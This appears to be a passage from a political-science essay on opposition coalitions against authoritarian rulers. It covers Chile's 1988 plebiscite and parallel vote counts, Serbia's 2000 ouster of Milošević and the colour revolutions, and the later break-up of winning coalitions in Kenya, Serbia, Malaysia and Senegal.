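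González and Prem (2018), in *Can television bring down a dictator?*, combined national surveys taken before the vote with official election data. They found that exposure to television increased the opposition's vote, and that the effect was large compared with similar estimates from democracies. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that firms linked to Pinochet lost value on the stock market after the television campaigns began. Investors evidently thought his chances had worsened, but the price changes alone don't show how much of this was due to the broadcasts rather than other campaign news.

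Morales and Rubilar argue that No was ahead before the broadcasts started. They use polls by CERC, a Chilean research centre.

| | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | 37.7% | 33.2% |
| August 1988 | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| September 1988, first poll | 47.0% | 19.6% |
| September 1988, second poll | 53.3% | 20.2% |
| Result, all votes cast | 54.7% | 43.0% |

Support for No rose almost 13 points between August and the last poll, which is consistent with the television broadcasts having had an effect. But that poll underestimated the Yes vote by 23 points, probably because many of Pinochet's supporters said they were undecided, so the lead it showed is unreliable. People who watched the broadcasts more often were also more likely to support No, but opponents of Pinochet had more reason to watch. The broadcasts would have decided the outcome only if they moved about 424,000 people from Yes to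 No, or persuaded a larger number who would have stayed home to vote No. They may have done so, but neither study rules out that No would have won by a smaller margin without them.

### Two counts of the same vote

The opposition expected fraud and adopted a safeguard used in the Philippines. In 1986 a citizens' group there, NAMFREL, had collected results independently and shown that Marcos had lost the presidential election. The National Democratic Institute (NDI) took four Chilean leaders to Manila the next year to see how NAMFREL worked, and later sent NAMFREL organisers to Chile.

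The No campaign decided to post teams at all 22,247 voting tables and wanted more than 100,000 volunteers to staff them. The teams watched the count and sent in copies of the official result forms. No single party could easily have staffed this operation, so it was one of the clearest practical benefits of the alliance. The CFE, which was formally neutral, sent observers to a random sample of about 10 percent of the tables. Each of its data collectors took reports from at most 40 tables and passed them to a hidden computer centre, so an attack on one collector could not stop the count. A bomb exploded at the CFE's headquarters a few days before the vote. The power failed on election night, but both organisations had their own generators.

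A trustworthy count can also help an alliance to form. If the opposition has a 60 percent chance of winning the vote, and there is a 50 percent chance that the ruler would respect a defeat, the opposition's chance of taking office, *p* in the inequality, is 30 percent. If an independent count raises the chance that the ruler respects a defeat to 80 percent, *p* rises to 48 percent, which makes a promise of future office worth proportionally more.

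### The night of 5 October

On 30 September, the American ambassador, Harry Barnes, warned Washington that Pinochet would use violence to stop the process if the No vote was clearly winning. Regime officials had revealed the plan to American intelligence and election monitors, according to the National Security Archive (2018), an American research institute. The United States warned the government, the army and the secret police not to go ahead, and voiced its concern publicly on 3 October.

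On election night, the government announced that Yes was leading and then stopped issuing results. A military informant told the CIA that this was meant to bring supporters of both sides into the streets, so that the army could restore order and suspend the vote. The plan required the security forces to leave the centre of Santiago open to crowds. According to Kornbluh's documents, the national police thwarted it by refusing to lift their cordon, while Merloe credits the commander of the Santiago garrison.

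The results of the independent counts reached people whose support Pinochet needed. Andrés Allamand, who had been one of the observers in the Philippines, led National Renewal, a right-wing party that had supported the Yes vote. International observers told his party what the two counts showed. Allamand then telephoned military figures to say that the party would not support a fraud.

According to *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency report, the government cut the other junta members off from the official results early in the evening. They too had to follow the count through the No campaign until they met Pinochet at 1:05 in the morning. On his way in, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that No appeared to have won, in order to limit Pinochet's options.

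Pinochet had a document ready for the junta to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice, telling him he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. The police commander, Rodolfo Stange, and the army's representative, Humberto Gordon, also refused. At 2 a.m. the government announced that No had more than 53 percent with almost 72 percent of the votes counted, and half an hour later the interior minister conceded.

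The DIA report is raw intelligence and partly relays Matthei's own version, so it may flatter him. It also makes the counts' contribution hard to judge. Matthei and Stange had already discussed what to do if Pinochet tried to overturn a defeat, and they might have refused him even without the opposition's figures. But they would have found it harder to call the election lost while the only published results showed Yes ahead.

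An accurate count cannot make a ruler leave if the security forces stay loyal. Venezuela's opposition published tally sheets showing that it had won the 2024 presidential election, but the government remained in power. Even in Chile, where the Concertación won the 1989 elections, Pinochet remained president until March 1990 and commanded the army until 1998.

### How a sample can check a national count

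The CFE's method is now known as parallel vote tabulation or a "quick count". By Merloe's figures, citizen groups have used it successfully more than 200 times in over 50 countries. The organisers draw a random sample from a list of all polling stations, giving every station the same chance of selection. They send an observer to each sampled station to watch the vote and the count, copy down the result and report it to a data centre. Staff there check the reports for obvious errors, then estimate each candidate's national share by dividing the candidate's votes in the sample by all the valid votes in it.

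The margin of error depends mainly on how many stations are in the sample and how much they differ. If *s* is the standard deviation of a candidate's share between stations, and *n* is the number of stations, the margin at the usual 95 percent level is

1.96 × *s* / √*n*

If *s* is 15 points, roughly two thirds of stations are within 15 points of the average. With 900 stations, the margin is then 1.96 × 15 / 30, or 0.98 points, so about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within one point of the true share. In a two-way contest, the margin on the lead is twice as large, because each point one side gains is lost by the other.

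| Stations in the sample | Margin on one side's share | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 900 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| 2,225 (10 percent of Chile's tables) | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many polling stations. The size of the country hardly matters unless the sample covers a large share of its stations.

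Chile's 22,247 tables handled an average of 326 votes each, so 900 of them would have held more than 290,000. If the organisers had picked that many ballots at random from the whole country, the margin of error would have been only about 0.2 points. But neighbours tend to vote alike, so after the first hundred ballots from a table, each additional one adds very little information. With *s* at 15 points, 900 whole tables are about as informative as 10,000 ballots picked individually at random.

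The No side won 56 percent of the valid votes, six points more than it needed. With the same *s*, a truly random sample of about 30 tables would probably have been enough to show that Pinochet had lost. A result of 50.5 to 49.5 would have required about 3,500 tables. A sample is therefore least useful in a very close election, which is also when the ruler has to steal the fewest votes to win. The opposition then needs copies of the forms from every station, like those the No campaign collected.

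### What can go wrong with the estimate

The simple formula is for stations of equal size. Suppose half the stations are in villages, with 100 voters each and 70 percent support for the ruler, and half are in cities, with 500 voters each and 40 percent support. The ruler has 45 percent of the total vote, but averaging the stations' percentages gives 55 percent and wrongly shows a win. Adding up the votes before calculating the percentage corrects this error. It also gives large stations more influence on the estimate, so the true margin of error may be wider than the one the formula gives.

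Missing reports are a bigger problem, because a larger sample does not correct for them. If observers cannot enter or report from 15 percent of stations, and the ruler has 90 percent of the vote there and 45 percent elsewhere, his true share is about 52 percent. The estimate would still be 45 percent, with a calculated margin of error of about one point, and the opposition would wrongly believe it had won.

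Early returns are also a poor substitute for a random sample. The first results that reached the No campaign put it ahead by 62 to 37 percent, about six points above its final share. One possible explanation is that polling tables in and around the capital, where surveys had found No stronger, reported first. An opposition that announces such a figure may wrongly allege fraud when its lead shrinks.

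Finally, the results that observers copy must reflect genuine votes. A parallel count can catch officials who change the figures after the stations have finished counting, but if someone has stuffed the ballot boxes, the false votes go into the estimate too. Organisers therefore keep the sample secret. A ruler who knew which 900 stations were in it could concentrate the stuffing there, and the estimate would seem to confirm a false national total.

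Even a perfect parallel count measures only the votes cast. Pinochet had almost complete control of television outside the opposition's 15 minutes a day, and mayors who answered to the government could obstruct the opposition. If he had won a majority under those conditions, an accurate count would have confirmed his victory and perhaps made the plebiscite look fairer than it was.

### Does checking deter fraud?

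We cannot tell from Chile whether the observers deterred officials from changing the count, because every table was supposed to have observers. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, tested this in Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010. Polling centres posted their results outside and sent copies to a provincial office and then to Kabul. The process took about a month, which gave candidates time to have the figures changed. Callen and Long photographed the posted forms and compared them with the official results for each station, whereas a parallel vote tabulation checks the national total.

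The researchers chose 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals. On election day, staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 randomly selected centres, saying that someone would photograph the forms the next day and check them for discrepancies. They visited all 471 centres the next morning, but only the managers who had received letters knew in advance.

Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials 18.9 percent of the time at centres without a letter. The letters reduced this to 8.1 percent and cut the votes recorded for the best-connected candidate in each province by about a quarter, from roughly 21 to 15 per station. The effect on theft is statistically strong, but the effect on votes falls just short of the usual standard of significance in most versions of the analysis. Votes for well-connected candidates also seemed to be lower at centres within a kilometre of one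 that received a letter, so managers may have warned each other.

The figures on the photographed forms differed from those on the Kabul versions at 78 percent of the stations where the researchers could compare them. At one station, the posted form recorded votes for several candidates, while the Kabul version recorded none and named a different manager. The team could photograph only about 17 percent of the forms, because most were missing or nobody had posted them. If people removed forms where they planned to cheat, the true rate was higher than 78 percent.

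The missing forms also complicate the experiment. Managers who received letters were more likely to leave a form for the researchers to photograph, so the two groups of photographs are not fully comparable. Callen and Long therefore estimated a range of 9 to 17 fewer votes changed per station for candidates connected to the provincial official in charge of adding up the votes. The uncertainty around those figures is wide enough to include no effect, so the data on stolen materials are the best evidence that the letters worked.

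The photograph project cost just over $100,000, while the largest foreign observer mission spent about $10 million and reached about 85 polling centres. However, the researchers worked only in relatively safe cities, and the cheating they studied was mostly by individual candidates with friends in the election offices. Those friends also ran some risk, because a complaints commission with United Nations backing threw out about a quarter of all ballots that year, changing the winners of 30 seats. Officials who take orders from the ruler and expect his protection may care much less about a photograph.

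## Serbia 2000, from a united list to the ruler's removal

Slobodan Milošević lost the Yugoslav presidential election of 24 September 2000. Chile's junta had refused to help Pinochet overturn an accurate count, but Milošević's officials lowered his opponent's reported share of the vote to force a second round. He conceded only after hundreds of thousands of people had gathered in Belgrade and the police and army had failed to stop them. Some political scientists drew from these events a model of how oppositions can defeat authoritarian rulers. Others think the ruler's weakness mattered more than anything the opposition did.

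### Eighteen parties and one candidate

By 2000, Yugoslavia consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Milošević's term as federal president ran until mid-2001, but on 27 July 2000 he called an early election. *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions* (Way, 2008) suggests that he feared the electricity grid, which NATO had bombed in 1999, would not survive another winter. According to International Crisis Group's *Yugoslavia's Presidential Election* (2000), he also expected a weak opponent, either an elderly former central bank governor or one of the two veterans of Zajedno, Zoran Đinđić and Vuk Drašković, whom he could portray as servants of NATO.

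Eighteen parties and an independent trade union united on 6 August as the Democratic Opposition of Serbia (DOS), with Vojislav Koštunica as their candidate. A timeline published by Barricade describes Đinđić as the main force behind the alliance. His existing bloc was level with Milošević's Socialists in polls in late 1999, but he thought it could not win without nationalist voters.

The alliance tested several possible candidates in opinion polls before choosing Koštunica, a constitutional lawyer who led a small nationalist party. He had never belonged to the Communist party or negotiated with Milošević for a post. He condemned the NATO bombing and rejected the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, so the government could hardly call him a Western agent. Đinđić said in an interview that most Serbs found his own position too pro-European so soon after the bombing and sanctions. Some partners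 disliked Koštunica's nationalism, and one, Nenad Čanak, told rallies to "hold your nose and vote for Kostunica".

The polls made it easier for Đinđić to stand aside, because they showed that he had little chance of becoming president. Koštunica also promised to serve for only a year and then hold fair elections. His party was too small to govern without its allies, which made him less of a threat to them. Đinđić could still hope to become prime minister of Serbia, a post he took in January 2001.

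Drašković refused to join and instead put forward Vojislav Mihailović, the mayor of Belgrade. But the Radicals, who were in government with Milošević, also ran their own candidate, so neither side was fully united. By mid-September, most of the more reliable polls put Koštunica at about 43 percent and Milošević at 25 percent.

### Otpor and the turnout drive

Much of the campaign's energy came from Otpor ("Resistance"), a movement that Belgrade students founded in 1998. According to USIP's *Whither the Bulldozer?* (2001), it eventually claimed more than 70,000 activists and set up offices outside Belgrade, where the opposition parties had often neglected to organise. Its members painted graffiti, put up posters and performed street sketches that mocked the government, to show that people could defy Milošević in public. Otpor had no formal hierarchy, so the police could not stop it by arresting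 its leaders. The sight of officers beating students brought in more recruits.

Fear and resignation remained serious obstacles. A late August poll put Koštunica ahead by 35 to 23 percent, but 46 percent of those polled still expected Milošević to stay in office. In the last week of August, state radio and television gave the alliance 21 minutes of coverage, all of it hostile, and the government nine hours and 38 minutes. The opposition campaigned hard to raise turnout because it thought a high vote would help its candidates and be harder to steal. International Crisis Group reported that opposition leaders also thought flagrant fraud would make people more willing to protest.

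### A missing majority

Koštunica needed more than half of the votes cast to avoid a runoff. The alliance's count, based on reports from polling stations, showed that he had won outright, but the Federal Electoral Commission gave him 48.96 percent to Milošević's 38.62 and scheduled a second round for 8 October.

Little fraud was needed to deny Koštunica a first-round victory. The commission's corrected figures, published after Milošević fell, gave Koštunica 50.24 percent and Milošević 37.15. Koštunica had passed the halfway mark by only about 12,000 votes. AIM Press' *Post-Electoral Serbia* lists Drašković's party among the worst losers of the September elections, but its candidate, Mihailović, won about 145,000 votes. If he had taken another 12,000 from Koštunica, there would have been a genuine runoff.

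With a lead of 13 points, Koštunica would probably have won a fair second round. But the alliance refused to take part, because that would have meant accepting a false result and giving the same officials two more weeks to prepare. Pop-Eleches and Robertson write that important members of the regime began to defect only after the opposition had presented its parallel count.

### From the coal mines to parliament

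The opposition called strikes and road blockades, and many others began spontaneously. The most important strike began on 29 September at the Kolubara mines, whose coal generated about half of Serbia's electricity. When police tried to break the strike on 4 October, thousands of people came from nearby towns to support the miners, and the police let them through. The same day, the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential vote, which would have kept Milošević in office until 2001.

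The alliance gave Milošević until three o'clock on the afternoon of 5 October to accept defeat. *Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic 2006) puts the crowd in Belgrade that day at about 800,000, using a figure from a Serbian weekly. Police fired tear gas, but protesters broke into the federal parliament and set it on fire, then took over the state television building. Two people died, neither of them shot. Milošević conceded on the evening of 6 October, and Koštunica took office the following day.

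### Why the security forces held back

The police allegedly had orders to fire. Otpor had been preparing for this for months and had studied why earlier protests failed. In March 1991, demonstrators had fought the police, and by evening there were tanks in the streets. In 1996–97, the crowds had gradually dwindled. Otpor's planners therefore wanted to bring a million people to Belgrade quickly and to get the security forces to disobey any order to shoot. A huge crowd would block the city's narrow streets and make it impossible to clear them without a massacre.

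Otpor was more hopeful about the army than about the police, on whom Milošević had spent more. Most soldiers were young conscripts who shared the political views of their friends and families. Otpor condemned the NATO bombing in its posters and invited reservists who had fought in Kosovo to speak at rallies, so that soldiers would not see the protesters as traitors. The alliance's leaders included a former army chief of staff, Momčilo Perišić. Even so, Binnendijk and Marovic report that the opposition had no contact with serving generals and no guarantee that the army would stay out. Marovic had been an Otpor leader, so he had no obvious reason to understate its success.

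On the night before the protest, opposition leader Đinđić met Milorad Ulemek, known as Legija, who commanded the secret police's Special Operations Unit. Legija agreed not to act against the demonstrators as long as they did not attack his men. The agreement probably prevented bloodshed, but it left a dangerous commander in place. A Serbian court later convicted Legija of organising Đinđić's assassination in 2003.

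Some protesters were ready to fight. Velimir Ilić, the mayor of Čačak, led about 1,000 armed men to Belgrade, many of them former soldiers and police officers. Way quotes Đinđić as saying later that an opposition must show it is ready to use violence if the government does. But USIP treats the events as a largely nonviolent revolution, and most of the crowd was peaceful. Officers who held back may have been reluctant to shoot peaceful citizens, afraid of armed ones, or both.

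### The electoral model

Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik see Serbia as part of a wave of "electoral revolutions". Their 2006 paper, *International diffusion and postcommunist electoral revolutions*, describes a set of methods that activists could carry from one country to another. The opposition parties unite and work with civic groups to register voters, run an ambitious campaign and persuade people that their votes matter. They also monitor the election and prepare to protest if the ruler loses but refuses to leave.

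Oppositions had already used most of these methods before the wave, in the Philippines in 1986 and Chile in 1988. In late 1997, Slovak opposition leaders met American diplomats and democracy organisations at Vienna airport to plan a similar campaign, and they defeated Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar the next year. Mečiar accepted the result, but Serbia's opposition had to force Slobodan Milošević to accept his defeat.

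Bunce and Wolchik's *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries* draws on more than 200 interviews and compares eleven elections in nine countries to learn why some opposition attempts failed. The opposition came to power after six of them: Slovakia in 1998, Croatia and Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. It failed in Armenia in 2003 and 2008, Azerbaijan in 2003 and 2005, and Belarus in 2006. Their *Democratization by Elections?* (2009) covers a wider set of fourteen attempts between 1996 and 2009, of which eight succeeded.

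*Defeating Dictators* (Bunce and Wolchik 2010) contains an earlier version of the comparison, which also covered eleven elections but classed five as victories and six as failures. Opposition parties had formed coalitions in the failed attempts too, so unity alone could not explain the victories. The level of repression, earlier protests and the amount of American aid could not explain them either. The clear difference, according to *Defeating Dictators*, was that the successful oppositions worked with civic groups and foreign activists to run elaborate campaigns, with voter drives, monitoring and plans for protest, while the others ran more passive ones.

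This finding has two weaknesses. Anyone who judges a campaign after the election knows whether it worked, so a winning campaign is likely to look better planned than a losing one. A ruler also partly decides how ambitious his opponents can be, because opposition parties can't organise a national voter drive if their activists are in jail and their donors are afraid. Oppositions won in countries with both strong and weak economies, but the rulers who survived generally had good economic records, which suggests that they were harder to beat.

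### What travelled to Georgia, Ukraine and Belarus

Veterans of the Serbian campaign helped to train activists in other countries. The table compares Serbia with two later successes and one failure.

| | Opposition at the election | Youth movement | Crowds | Security forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia 2000 | 18-party alliance, one candidate | Otpor | About 800,000 | Mostly stood aside |
| Georgia 2003 | Main parties on separate lists | Kmara | Tens of thousands | Barely resisted |
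| Ukraine 2004 | United behind one candidate in the runoff | Pora | Nearly a million | Guarded buildings but did not attack |
| Belarus 2006 | Most leaders behind one candidate | Zubr | Thousands | Dispersed the protest and made arrests |

Georgia's opposition copied Serbia's youth movement, election monitoring and protests, but did not run on a joint list. The fraudulent election of November 2003 was parliamentary, so President Eduard Shevardnadze was not on the ballot. On 22 November, the opposition leader Mikheil Saakashvili led protesters into parliament, and Shevardnadze resigned the next day. Bunce and Wolchik call this a coup by the opposition, although they count it as an electoral revolution.

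In Ukraine, protests began on 22 November 2004, the day after a fraudulent runoff between Viktor Yushchenko and the government's candidate, Viktor Yanukovych. Organisers kept the crowds more disciplined than Serbia's had been. Volunteers formed a buffer between protesters and police, and an opposition television channel broadcast live from the main square all night so nobody could attack the camp unseen. At the end of the first week, someone at President Kuchma's headquarters ordered 10,000 interior ministry troops to mobilise with live ammunition, but no crackdown followed. The Supreme Court ordered a new runoff, which Yushchenko won. The protesters may have stayed nonviolent less because of Serbian advice than because violent clashes in 2001 had discredited an earlier Ukrainian protest movement.

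The opposition in Belarus followed the model closely. Most of its leaders backed Alyaksandr Milinkevich for president, though a second opposition candidate ran. Otpor veterans helped Zubr, and protesters set up tents in the capital as Ukrainians had done. President Alyaksandr Lukashenka was never in danger of losing power. The state controlled about 80 percent of the economy and employed many people on short contracts, so they could lose their livelihoods if they joined the opposition. Most of the activists Way met were unemployed or lived from petty trade.

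### Way's objection and the reply

Way uses Belarus to argue that the opposition's methods were not decisive. The size of the protests was also a poor predictor of the outcome. In Armenia, more than 100,000 people protested against a rigged election in 1996, but the government sealed off the capital and arrested 250 opposition leaders. In Kyrgyzstan, President Askar Akayev fled in 2005 when faced with a rally of about 10,000 people.

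In Way's account, rulers near Western Europe were vulnerable because Western governments put heavy pressure on them. Rulers elsewhere in the region could survive if they had at least one of three supports: a well-organised ruling party, security forces that had won a major conflict, or control of the economy. Armenia's army had won a war against Azerbaijan, and Lukashenka controlled Belarus's economy. Shevardnadze had none of the three. His party had fallen apart by early 2002, and his interior minister later said that the police had not been paid for three months. In Ukraine, businessmen financed much of Yushchenko's campaign, which cost an estimated $100 million or more. Former allies of Shevardnadze and Kuchma led the movements that removed them.

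In *Debating the Color Revolutions* (2009), Bunce and Wolchik accept that such conditions make some rulers more vulnerable than others, but reply that even very weak regimes often last. They argue that the new campaign methods persuaded people to vote for the opposition instead of staying at home, and tipped very close elections in Serbia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Mark Beissinger, another scholar of the region, adds in the same debate that a ruler's weakness cannot explain why the revolutions looked so alike or came so close together. Way answers that foreign examples were one contingent factor among several.

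Later events raised problems for both explanations. Way had described Moldova's Communists as the closest thing to a strong ruling party in the former Soviet Union, but they lost power in 2009 after a leading member defected. He had also identified Armenia and Belarus as vulnerable to defections. Armenia's leader fell to mass protests in 2018, whereas Lukashenka survived much larger ones in 2020. Way's conditions seem more useful for judging which rulers are at risk than for predicting when one will fall. The electoral model is no better at predicting timing, and the opposition in Belarus adopted most of it in 2006 without coming close to power.

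### Technique and weakness in Serbia

By the time Serbia voted, it had lost four wars and endured years of sanctions and 78 days of bombing. The government was behind with state wages, and people in the security services sensed that Milošević would not last much longer. On 18 September 2000, the European Union's foreign ministers promised to lift sanctions if Serbs chose democratic change. Western governments had also paid for much of the opposition's training and equipment. Because foreign governments both weakened Milošević and strengthened his opponents, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

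Serbia had had large protests before, but in 1997 Milošević could concede the local elections and keep power. By 2000, the country was poorer and had lost control of Kosovo, and the opposition had Otpor, a better candidate and a parallel vote count. Milošević also had more to lose, since he could not concede the presidency and remain in charge.

Milošević governed for more than a year after the war in Kosovo ended in June 1999. In mid-2000, half of the electorate was undecided about the presidency, and the International Crisis Group did not foresee the opposition's revival. Koštunica opened a lead within weeks of his nomination, much too fast for the state's slow decline to explain it. The start of any campaign would have won over some undecided voters, but the choice of candidate probably mattered a great deal, because many Serbs had already given up on Milošević without finding an opposition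 leader they trusted.

The claim that campaign methods tipped a very close election only partly fits Serbia. Koštunica was 13 points ahead of Milošević, so he would probably have led without the turnout drive. But the drive may well have supplied the 12,000 votes that gave him a first-round majority, and therefore a clear case that Milošević had stolen the election.

On 5 October, the state's weakness and the opposition's methods both affected whether police commanders would obey an order to fire. A commander given that order faced much the same gamble as the minister in the earlier inequality, and would do better to disobey when *q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × (*L* + *c*). Here *q* is the opposition's chance of taking power, *W* is the value of the commander's position under a new government, *L* is its value if the ruler survives, and *c* is the punishment for disobeying. The table shows how high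 *q* must be for disobeying to be the better choice, with *c* kept at 20 and invented values for *W* and *L*.

| | New government threatens reprisals (*W* = 40) | New government promises none (*W* = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler can pay well (*L* = 60) | 67% | 50% |
| Ruler is nearly bankrupt (*L* = 20) | 50% | 33% |

Wars and sanctions had lowered *L*. Koštunica raised *W* by promising that there would be no revenge and that he would not send Milošević to The Hague. Either change alone lowers the required chance to 50 percent, and together they lower it to 33 percent. The parallel count and the crowd then raised *q*, and by the afternoon of 5 October a commander in Belgrade could reasonably have put *q* well above both figures.

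## What happens to coalition agreements after victory

Koštunica and Đinđić defeated Milošević together in October 2000, but by the following August Koštunica's party had left Đinđić's government. Winning opposition coalitions often split. The commitment problem that makes alliances hard to form worsens after victory, because the winner controls appointments and needs the partners less.

Suppose a candidate has promised a partner 30 percent of the value of office, and has a 60 percent chance of winning with the partner but 20 percent without. On a scale where holding office alone is worth 100 points, the alliance is worth 0.6 × 70, or 42 points, to the candidate, compared with 20 for running alone. After the victory, keeping the promise leaves the winner with 70 points, and breaking it leaves

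100 × (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the chance that the partner's departure will cost the winner office. The winner should therefore keep the promise only if *d* is above 30 percent. That chance is usually low for a president and much higher for a prime minister who needs the partner's votes, unless another party will replace them.

Coalition members who break with their partners after victory often replace them with the old ruling party. Before the election, a partner who leaves may hand victory to the ruler, but afterwards the defeated party may be too weak to seem a threat and eager to return to government. In Kenya, Odinga's faction campaigned alongside KANU within three years of defeating it. Koštunica became prime minister of Serbia in 2004 with the support of Milošević's Socialists, and BERSATU brought UMNO back into Malaysia's government in 2020.

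| Coalition | Main promise | In writing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2002 | A new post of prime minister for Odinga | Yes, a memorandum | Kibaki dropped it; the coalition split in 2005 |
| Serbia 2000 | Koštunica to be federal president for one year | No known text | He stayed more than two years; his party left the Serbian government in 2001 |
| Malaysia 2018 | Mahathir to hand over to Anwar | Yes, but with no date | Mahathir delayed; BERSATU left in February 2020 |
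| Senegal 2000 | Niasse to be prime minister | No known text | Wade dismissed him in March 2001 |
| Senegal 2024 | Faye and Sonko to govern together | No known text | Faye dismissed Sonko in May 2026 |
| Chile 1989 | Shared ministries and joint candidates | Electoral pacts | The parties governed together until 2010 |

### Kenya's memorandum

The 2002 memorandum promised Odinga the post of prime minister, which did not exist, so Kibaki could honour it only by supporting a constitutional change that would reduce his own power. According to Wahman (2013), in *Motståndskraft i konkurrensutsatta autokratier*, a Swedish article on the resilience of competitive authoritarian regimes, Kibaki instead gave the most important ministries to politicians from his own ethnic group and abandoned the plan for a prime minister. The coalition had promised a draft constitution within 100 days, but the referendum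 on a draft did not take place until November 2005.

That draft would have left most of the president's power intact. Odinga's LDP campaigned against it with KANU, and voters rejected it. Kibaki then dismissed his cabinet and left the LDP faction out of the next one. Odinga's side formed the Orange Democratic Movement with its KANU allies. Kibaki had prepared for the loss by bringing several KANU members of parliament into the government in 2004.

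The split hurt Kibaki at the next election because he no longer had Odinga's voters. He named 19 of the 22 electoral commissioners himself, despite a cross-party agreement to consult parliament, and appointed five loyal judges two days before the vote in December 2007. Officials declared him the winner, although an exit poll by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation, had put Odinga six points ahead. The violence that followed killed more than 1,000 people.

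### Two offices in Serbia and one in Malaysia

The Serbian partners held separate offices. Koštunica was federal president, and Đinđić became prime minister of Serbia after the alliance won 176 of the 250 seats in the Serbian parliament in December 2000. But they had never settled their disagreement over the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. In June 2001, under pressure from foreign donors, Đinđić's government sent Milošević there. Koštunica, who had promised voters he would not do this, said nobody had told him beforehand.

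Koštunica's party left the government that August, and in 2002 the other parties expelled it from the alliance and took away its 45 seats for several months. Koštunica broke a promise too, by remaining president until the Yugoslav federation ended in early 2003. The alliance broke up later that year, after Đinđić's assassination.

In Malaysia, the king pardoned Anwar within a week of the 2018 election, as the partners had planned. Mahathir spoke publicly of handing over power after about two years but would not name a date. On 21 February 2020, the alliance's leaders agreed to let him choose one. Two days later, politicians from BERSATU and a faction of Anwar's party met leaders of UMNO and PAS to arrange a new majority. Mahathir resigned the next day. On 1 March, Muhyiddin became prime minister with UMNO's support.

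Mahathir's delay gave Anwar's opponents time to organise, but Mahathir refused to govern with UMNO as a party and lost his own post too. The defectors from BERSATU and Anwar's party did more than he did to bring down the government. BERSATU had grown from 13 seats to 26, largely by accepting politicians who had left UMNO, so an alliance with UMNO would reunite many of its members with old colleagues. Under parliamentary government, Anwar's allies could exclude him once they had found a majority without him. He finally became prime minister in November 2022, with UMNO's support.

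### Senegal in 2001 and 2026

Wade kept his promise to Niasse for about eleven months. He made Niasse prime minister in April 2000, while the Socialists still controlled parliament and Wade needed allies. In January 2001, voters approved a constitution that allowed the president to dissolve parliament. Wade used this power in February and dismissed Niasse in March. In the April election, Wade's coalition won 89 of the 120 seats and Niasse's party won 11.

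Faye and Sonko seemed to have a stronger bond, since they belonged to the same party, Pastef, and had campaigned in 2024 on the slogan "Sonko is Diomaye, Diomaye is Sonko". Faye made Sonko prime minister after winning the presidency. But it was unclear whether Faye would run again in 2029 or step aside for Sonko, according to Brookings' *A new schism in Senegal marks uncharted territory for Africa’s democratic beacon* (2026). In July 2025, Sonko complained that he lacked the authority to govern. Faye then revived the wider coalition behind his 2024 campaign and replaced its coordinator with a former prime minister under Sall. By December, Sonko was telling a rally that "Diomaye is not Sonko".

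Faye and Sonko split over policy as well as over how to share power. They disagreed about how to deal with $13 billion of debt that Sall's government had hidden. Faye negotiated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), while Sonko called restructuring the debt a disgrace. Brookings sees the argument partly as a sign of political maturity, because it was about a real policy choice.

Faye dismissed Sonko on 22 May 2026. Four days later, parliament elected Sonko as its speaker. Pastef held 130 of the 165 seats (Associated Press, 2026), so Sonko could retaliate in ways that Niasse could not. That prospect did not deter Faye, but the dismissal left him without a majority. In July, Faye founded his own party, Kiraay. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports that on 14 November Sonko called the political divorce complete and said that the two had not spoken since June. Three days later, Pastef announced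 that Faye and 31 others, including six ministers, had lost their membership by joining another party.

At the start of December 2026, Sonko and Faye were in open conflict over the budget, which Faye's government had adopted by decree. Sonko called this unconstitutional, while the government insisted that it was legal. *Dans le New York Times : Sonko rompt le silence* (Ka, 2026) reports that Sonko thought the real issue was Faye's failure to keep promises to voters. Faye was more conciliatory in public. *Relations avec Ousmane Sonko* (Diop, 2026) reports that he said on 29 November that he did not think such trials had to end in a break.

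Faye gained the power to dissolve parliament on 2 December, two years after its first sitting. If he used it, an election would have to follow within 60 to 90 days (Sane 2026, *Dissolution de l'Assemblée nationale*). Sonko wanted an election, but by 3 December Faye had not said whether he would call one (Silva 2026, *Senegal Speaker Wants Parliament Dissolved*). Wade had used a dissolution to get rid of a weak partner. Faye would be taking a much greater risk, because Pastef could win again.

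### Why Chile was different

Chile's Concertación won four presidential elections in a row and governed for 20 years. One reason was an electoral system that Pinochet's government had designed to help the right. Each district elected two members of parliament, and the leading list took both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the second list.

Suppose the right had 45 percent of a district's vote, the Christian Democrats 22, the Socialists and their allies 21, and minor candidates 12. Together, the Concertación parties would have 43 percent and win one of the district's two seats. If they ran separately, the right would have more than twice the Christian Democrats' vote and win both. The electoral system penalized a split at every parliamentary election, long after the dictatorship had ended.

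Chile replaced the system in 2015. At the next election, in 2017, the Christian Democrats ran their own parliamentary list and presidential candidate. This fits the argument, although the old alliance had already lost power once and had since taken in the Communists, whom many Christian Democrats distrusted. Wahman and Arriola found that electoral rules may do little to bring opposition parties together, but in Chile they seem to have helped keep an existing alliance together.

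The parties also shared power inside the ministries. A minister from one party usually had a deputy from another, which made it harder for either party to use the ministry only for itself. Politicians who agreed to run in a difficult district for the good of the alliance could often expect a government job if they lost.

Choosing presidential candidates was riskier for the coalition, and the parties came to use primaries. In 1999 the Socialist Ricardo Lagos beat the Christian Democrat Andrés Zaldívar by 71 to 29 percent, and the Christian Democrats accepted the result though they had held the presidency since 1990. The constitution barred presidents from immediate re-election, so the losers knew the office would soon be open again. For the 2009 election, the parties held only a limited primary and kept out a young Socialist deputy, Marco Enríquez-Ominami. He ran as an independent and won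 20 percent in the first round. The right won the runoff in January 2010.

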